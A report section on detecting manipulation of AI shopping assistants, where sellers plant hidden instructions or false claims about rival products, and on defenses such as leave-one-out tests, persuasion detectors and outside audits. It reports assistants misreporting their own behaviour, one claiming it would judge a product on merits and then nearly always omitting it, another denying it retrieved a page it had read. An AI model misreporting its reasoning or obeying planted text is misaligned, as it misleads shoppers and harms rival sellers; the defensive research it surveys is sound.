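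In *Fault Trees* (1978), the best-known experiment on missing options, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often each of several problems was to blame when a car wouldn't start. Some participants saw six specific problems and a category for everything else, while others saw only three of those problems and the same general category. The second group should have added the missing problems' share to the general category, but they gave much of it to the problems still on the list. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

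A shopper looking at three cameras may likewise underestimate how many good ones are missing from the list. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were estimating causes, not choosing products.

Most later experiments left out some of a product's features instead of whole products. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) described a car to students by its price and three good features. On a scale from −4 to 4, students who saw only this car rated it 1.29 on average. Students who also read about a second car, which had six other good features, rated the first car 0.66. Reading about the second car reminded them of features missing from the first car's description.

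Listing the relevant features also helped. In another experiment, students rated the importance of a car's features by dividing 100% among them. When the list named only three features and "all other attributes", students gave those three 80.8%. When it named nine features, they gave the same three only 34.7%.

Knowledge may protect people too, though the evidence is mixed. In a bicycle experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, students who knew little or a moderate amount about bicycles overrated the importance of the features they had just read about, but experts did not. But only 18 of the 171 participants were experts, and the mechanics in the car experiment did poorly despite their experience.

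*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that reminding people to think about missing information can reduce the bias. But an assistant that has followed an instruction to omit a rival product is unlikely to give that reminder.

### User studies of hidden advertising

Experiments on advertising in chatbots give a rough idea of how well people notice commercial influence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers randomly made one in five books "sponsored" and varied how the system promoted them. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored.

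The detection score is the share of a participant's guesses that were correct, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias:

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
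| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most people failed to identify the promoted product because they didn't suspect any bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade them without hiding it, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did guessed correctly about 80% of the time. A shopper who already suspects an assistant of pushing a product may therefore be fairly good at telling which one.

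Much of the steering resembled suppression. The openly persuasive chatbot added caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and was much more likely to give them short, flat descriptions. These caveats and flat descriptions predicted a participant's choice of a sponsored book more strongly than any form of praise did. The researchers didn't vary the two separately, so they can't show that either caused the choices. The unsponsored books were still on the screen, yet few participants noticed how the chatbot was treating them. The absence of a product would probably be even harder to notice, because participants would have no description of it to compare.

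Labels did not work well in an earlier study either. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. About half noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them, and very few clicked the disclosure. Participants rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads.

In both studies, the chatbot's operator controlled the advertising. An assistant misled by planted text might behave differently, because its operator hasn't told it to persuade anyone. The researchers asked participants only about products or ads that were present. Tang, Sun and their coauthors warn that users may not know competing products exist, but their experiment didn't test this.

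No published study appears to have tested whether people notice a suppressed product. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) comes fairly close. It examines how assistants drop important information because of a user's stored preferences, but in its test another AI model played a non-expert reader and made a plan based on each answer. Harmful or uninformed plans rose from 20% to 23% in the worst condition, and the other conditions showed no reliable increase. The model could fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a person new to a subject often can't do.

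A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could remove a popular camera from the answers shown to half the participants, then ask everyone whether a good option was missing. The participants who saw complete answers would show how often people report a missing product when nobody has removed one.

### What a user can do

A shopper usually only needs to get the missing product back into consideration, which is much easier than proving that an attack took place.

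The simplest method is to name a rival, B, and ask how it compares, though this only works if the shopper has heard of B. If the planted text was an instruction to leave B out of a list, a direct question about B may get around that instruction. If the text contained a false claim about B, the assistant may repeat the claim, and the shopper can check it with B's maker. But the assistant could present the claim as established fact, as four assistants did with the earbuds' battery.

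A more specific question can bring back a product that the assistant had left out for ordinary reasons, so B's return would not prove that anyone had suppressed it. Malthouse and colleagues ran tests without planted text. L.L.Bean appeared in 5.4% of answers when they described realistic shoppers looking for hiking jackets, and in 88.5% when they used phrases from the brand's own marketing.

A user who doesn't know any rival products can ask for ten cameras instead of three. The longer list may include camera B if another product only pushed it out of the top three.

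The shopper can also ask which products the assistant considered and why it rejected them. The answer may reveal a false claim, but it can also be unreliable. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would judge Edifier on its merits, then nearly always left it out. A shopper who read such a statement could reasonably but mistakenly trust the ranking.

Assistants can be wrong about which pages they have read. In Search Engine World's test, Perplexity opened the page twice and both times told the user that it couldn't retrieve the page. Its suggested follow-up questions quoted the claim about the battery. Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot never opened the page but answered anyway, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name. Only the page's owner could see from the server records which assistants had opened it.

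A second assistant may use different sources and react differently to planted text, as GPT-4o-mini and Opus did to the Edifier instruction. However, both assistants can find the same false claim and rely on it, and their lists can easily differ without any planted text. If one list includes a camera that the other omits, that is a good reason to look at the camera but weak evidence of an attack.

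The second assistant should answer the original question without seeing the first assistant's list. Models are poor at spotting what a list leaves out, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found with 240 vocabulary questions. The researchers gave models answer keys and asked them to correct any mistakes. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries added to the keys, but only 10% and 15% of the correct entries removed from them. A larger model found 37.5% of the missing entries but also suggested more than five unsupported additions for each complete key.

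Telling an LLM judge to look for omissions helps a little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that, for AI-written clinical notes, an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. About three quarters of the faulty notes still passed. A list of cameras is harder to check because the judge may have no complete record of the market to compare it with.

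Finally, the shopper can open the sources. This works well for exposing a visible false claim, especially if the shopper also opens the page of the product it attacks. But few shoppers may do this. A 2025 Pew Research Center article, cited in *Straight to the Product* (2026), reports that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. Those who do click won't see hidden text, and the answer may not link to the planted page.

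Better citations would only partly help. Nestaas and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to trace a model's decision to a particular source, and that users may not want to check every recommendation. Showing which text influenced the model could also teach attackers what to write.

A page that the assistant didn't choose may be more useful. A shop's full list of cameras, or a buying guide from a magazine the shopper already trusts, can include products the answer left out. It helps to look at one before asking the assistant and to write down the features that matter, because people in the car experiments judged more carefully when they had a fuller list in front of them. This takes time, though, and saving time is one of the main reasons to ask an assistant.

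## What platforms and outside auditors can check

A shopper sees only the finished answer, but the company that runs the assistant also has the pages the model read and can rerun the same request after changing them.

### Comparing the screen with the model's input

The simplest test compares the text a person sees with the text the model receives. The platform opens a page in an ordinary browser, records the words on the screen, and looks for words that appear only in the version it extracts for the model. It can delete those words before the model reads the page. This would catch the tiny white type that Nestaas and colleagues put on their camera page.

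Google's spam policies allow some hidden text, including text in slideshows, tooltips, and tabs and panels that open when clicked, as well as text for screen readers. A tool that deleted all hidden text could remove a camera's full specifications because the shop keeps them in a closed tab. The platform could open every tab first, but text for screen readers never appears on the screen, and a seller can put planted text there too.

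A site can also send one page to a search engine and a different one to people, which is called *cloaking*. To catch it, the platform has to fetch the page again without identifying itself as a search engine and compare the two versions. A platform can also compare a merchant's product feed with the merchant's site. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026) require merchants to help fix discrepancies between the two.

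The main weakness of this test is that it misses visible claims. If A's page shows everyone the claim that camera B is no longer made, the two versions match. Nestaas and colleagues point out that planted text doesn't have to be illegible, and in the SIREN experiments visible claims worked better than hidden ones. Removing hidden text would still force sellers to put their claims where shoppers and competitors can read them.

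### Leaving out one source at a time

A platform can also look for the page responsible for a missing product. It answers the question once with all the pages, then repeats it, leaving out one page each time, and checks which products reappear.

Suppose an assistant reads five pages and recommends cameras A, C and D. A's own page falsely states that B has been discontinued. These are invented results:

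| Page left out | Cameras recommended | Does B return? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, C, D | – |
| 1. A's product page | A, B, C | Yes |
| 2. B's product page | A, C, D | No |
| 3. Magazine buying guide | A, C, D | No |
| 4. Shop's list of cameras | A, C, D | No |
| 5. Blog post about C | A, D, E | No |

B returns only when page 1 is absent. A stays on the list because the magazine and the shop also describe it, so B isn't just filling a place that A left. If A had disappeared when B returned, B might simply have taken its place, and the platform would have to restore page 1 and delete only the sentence about B to test that sentence's effect.

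The test takes one extra model call per page, or five here, but a single answer per version is unreliable. Suppose B appears in 10% of answers when the model reads page 1 and 90% when it doesn't. With one run per version, there is about a 34% chance that removing at least one of the other four pages will seem to bring B back. If the platform runs each of the six versions five times and counts B as back only when it appears in at least three of the five, that chance falls to about 3%. The test then takes 30 calls, compared with one for an ordinary answer. A platform probably couldn't do this for every question, but it could for popular ones.

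The test fails if two pages carry the same text. If the blog post repeats page 1's claim about B, leaving out either page still leaves the other, so B stays missing from the answer and the test flags no page. The platform could leave out pages two at a time, but five pages make ten pairs and twenty pages make 190. Grouping pages that make the same claim and leaving out each group together would take fewer tests. The platform could also start with a few trusted pages that produce an answer including B, then add each of the other pages separately to see which one makes B disappear.

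Even a clear result shows only that a page influenced the answer. If the magazine had reported a real battery fault, leaving it out would also bring B back into the answer. Someone still has to read the page and decide whether the claim is fair.

Removing pages with planted text won't bring back a rival product if none of the remaining pages mentions it and the model doesn't recall it from training. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined search results for 20 product categories on the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. On one of the sites, one brand took nearly half of the top ten results. Reordering the results can't restore a brand that the search never returned, so their system searches again using product features that are rare in the first results. A platform investigating a missing product should therefore check whether the search returned it before blaming planted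 text.

### Combining separate answers

Another approach limits how much any one page can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, a system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers. In one version, the model writes the final answer from keywords that appear in many of the group answers. A few corrupt passages can affect only a few groups, and the researchers can calculate how many corrupt passages the system will tolerate.

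This method works well for facts. If five pages state whether camera B has a headphone socket and one is false, the correct answer wins four votes to one. But as Nestaas and colleagues observe, it is unclear how to apply the method when the model must choose among competing products. Each maker's page promotes its own camera, so five makers' pages could produce five different winners with one vote each.

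Putting A's and B's pages in the same group would let the model compare them, but it would also let A's text influence what the model concludes about B. The defense's keyword counting could leave out little-known products even without an attack, because a good camera that only one page mentions would lose to a mediocre one that all the pages mention.

It may be better to collect facts separately and compare the products afterward. Hou and colleagues do something like this with reviews. Their system keeps only claims about specific features, such as battery life, and merges claims that mean the same thing, so 50 copies of a compliment count no more than one. It doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a single false report of a battery fire would survive, and 50 genuine reports might carry little more weight than that one. The attack they tested promoted the lowest-ranked product by adding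 empty praise to its reviews, rather than disparaging a rival.

*ShieldRAG* (2026) also gets a separate candidate answer from each document, but then searches again with a question rewritten around each candidate. In shopping, this could bring B back into consideration if even one honest page recommended it. But the model would still have to make the final comparison, and the second search could return the same lie.

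### Detecting sales arguments

Three defenses from 2026 deal more directly with sellers' text. *SCI-Defense* has a language model score each listing on five kinds of persuasion: claims of authority, popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story or chain of reasoning that leads to the product. If a listing uses any of these forcefully, the system moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so the seller can appeal. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance.

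The researchers tested the system on 1,152 texts made with CORE, the method that revises a listing until it ranks first. The system caught 89.6% of the texts written as reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product into the top three.

Cruder defenses stopped about as many attacks as SCI-Defense but hurt more honest sellers. On a subset of 240 attacks, the researchers tried paraphrasing every listing in neutral language and, separately, cutting every description to 500 characters. Paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of the honest items out of the top three and shortening pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

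A false alarm rate of 1.2% is still a problem for a large marketplace. Suppose 1% of a million listings contain this kind of attack. At the rates in the study, the system would catch about 9,300 of them and flag about 11,900 honest listings, so most of the listings it demoted would be honest. The system also detected less than 1% of text that listed every imaginable use for a product, though such text improved the product's rank in 17.5% of queries. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize.

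The test included some disparagement of rivals. One fake review of a car hose claimed that a named rival failed under pressure and high heat, and the promoted hose rose from tenth place to first. But the researchers measured success by the promoted product's rank and didn't report what happened to the rivals named in the texts. They also assumed that attackers could change only their own listings. If a competitor posted such a review on B's listing and the system scored the review as part of the listing, it would demote B.

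### Asking the assistant to check its evidence

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make the assistant itself more careful. They gave models 600 shopping questions about products such as headphones, baby monitors and office chairs, along with sources that ChatGPT's shopping research had found. In each case they rewrote one source to promote a product that wasn't the best choice. They used 22 kinds of rewriting, including false claims about fit, hidden limitations and instructions to the model.

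The table shows how often the promoted product reached the top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of attack:

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rewrite of the source | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Attack, no defense | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Attack, told to ignore instructions in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Attack, told to require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
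| Attack, told to check claims for and against before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Telling the model to ignore instructions hardly helped, because most of these attacks worked by distorting the evidence. Checking each claim against the other sources helped most, but the promoted product still reached the top three far more often than it did with an honest source. None of these defenses is designed to identify the manipulated page, so there is no detection rate to report.

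All 22 attacks in the study promote a product, but the results also indicate which products were displaced. On Gemma, the share of lists with at least one of the best products in the top three fell only from 71.2% to 67.9% under attack, so the promoted product must have mostly displaced products other than the best ones, unlike in an attack aimed at suppressing the best product.

A defense can also make an assistant leave out good products. When the researchers asked Gemma to give reasons and citations for its choices, the share of lists that included a best product fell from 67.9% to 50.0%. These figures come from attacked cases, so they don't show how much the defenses would hurt honest sellers when there is no attack.

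### Demoting pages written to be cited

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, which has two parts. The first is a small ranking model trained to place an original page above a version rewritten to attract citations. The second is written advice on using sources, which the assistant receives along with the pages. A language model writes this advice by comparing successful and failed defenses. The researchers needed only 36 examples to build the system.

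The test of GEO Defender covered 616 cases, each with one rewritten page among ten. Without a defense, five models used the rewritten page as a source in 50.32% of answers on average, and GEO Defender cut this to 6.20%. On Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 52.92% to 5.52%. The defense also raised the models' average use of honest sources, measured against answers based on clean pages, from 87.80% to 94.12%, though on GPT-5.5 it fell from 89.66% to 86.68%.

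Those averages could hide harm to an individual seller, because one honest page can lose its citation while another gains one. More fundamentally, the rewritten pages contain the same facts as the originals. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. A ranking model can't detect intent, so an honest camera maker that hired a good copywriter might also lose its citation.

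Researchers disagree about which rewriting counts as an attack. *SCI-Defense* treats four of the nine rewriting methods in the original 2024 paper on generative engine optimization as legitimate, so it counts flagging them as a mistake. GEO Defender's tests count rewriting from that paper as an attack.

GEO Defender was also built and tested to counter promotion, in its case of a page rather than a product. Of the defenses in this report, the standing check has been tested most directly against false statements about a rival. Studies of the newer defenses could supply much of the missing evidence about rivals by recording every product's recommendation rate with and without the defense.

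### Auditing an assistant from outside

An outside auditor, such as a researcher or a consumer group, can test an assistant without seeing its internal workings. The auditor publishes two versions of a page for an invented camera, identical except that one contains planted text, and asks the assistant the same question many times with each version. The effect on a rival product is the share of answers that recommend it with the planted text minus the share that recommend it without. The auditor should record every product recommended in each answer, because tracking only the invented camera would miss any harm to rivals.

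The clean version of the page needs harmless text as long as the planted text, because otherwise the assistant might be reacting to the longer page. The CORE attack texts had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones. To avoid this problem, Wen and colleagues wrote honest and manipulated sources to the same ten-line template.

The number of runs depends on how large a drop the auditor wants to find. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level:

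| B's rate without planted text | B's rate with it | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 85% | 682 |
| 5% | 1% | 281 |

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but repeated answers to one question rarely are. The auditor should therefore use many questions and products as well as many runs. Swapping the planted text between two invented cameras also helps to separate the effect of the text from any preference the assistant has for one camera.

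An audit of suppression should count mentions, citations and recommendations separately, because an assistant may summarize every page before it recommends anything, as Bing did in the camera experiments.

This kind of audit tests whether an assistant is vulnerable, but it can't establish whether anyone is suppressing B today. To investigate a real page, the auditor can save it with the other search results, make a second copy of the set without the suspicious text, and give both sets to the same model through its developer interface. Comparing the answers isolates the effect of the text, but the test skips the public assistant's own search and filters.

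The platforms' rules also limit outside audits. Google prohibits automated searches without its express permission, and the auditor's planted text could count as spam. If the search engine demoted the test page halfway through, the auditor might conclude that the assistant had become more resistant to the text. Listing an invented camera would probably violate OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which require truthful listings. The auditor could ask for permission, but then the company would know which pages were part of the test.

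### What search engines and marketplaces forbid

Google bans text that a site hides from visitors solely to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background or text placed off-screen. Its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google made this clarification on May 15, 2026, applying existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

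A hidden instruction to omit camera B would clearly break Google's rule on hidden text, even though Google doesn't mention prompt injection by name. A visible lie about B may fall under the section on scams, which covers intentionally displaying false information about a business or service, but the examples there mostly involve impostors. Google can also demote a site after enough valid complaints about defamation, which gives B's maker another possible remedy.

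Microsoft has a more explicit rule against prompt injection, which Search Engine Land quotes. It applies to text aimed at Bing's language models, whether or not the text is hidden. When Microsoft rewrote its guidelines in February 2026, it also expanded the section on keyword stuffing to include content designed to trigger citations or AI responses, according to Search Engine Journal. The expanded section might cover planted text that contains no instruction.

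Marketplace rules focus on honesty. OpenAI bans fake reviews, fabricated endorsements and misrepresentation of products, and its terms for merchant feeds also bar defamatory or fraudulent content. Neither set of rules has a clause on hidden text or text addressed to the model, but OpenAI can remove any listing at its discretion. Amazon's *Product detail page rules* require accurate information that doesn't mislead customers about a product's qualities. Google's *Misrepresentation* policy for free product listings requires sellers to represent themselves and their own products truthfully, which doesn't obviously cover a false claim about a rival product.

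It is hard to tell how often anyone enforces these rules against planted text. Google warns on its policy page that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results, but it doesn't name any site it has penalized there. Bing's rule likewise says that sites may be demoted or delisted. Microsoft's response to the "Summarize with AI" buttons was at least partly technical. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that the company added protections to Copilot and was continuing to deploy more. Such protections can stop planted text from working without penalizing the company behind it.
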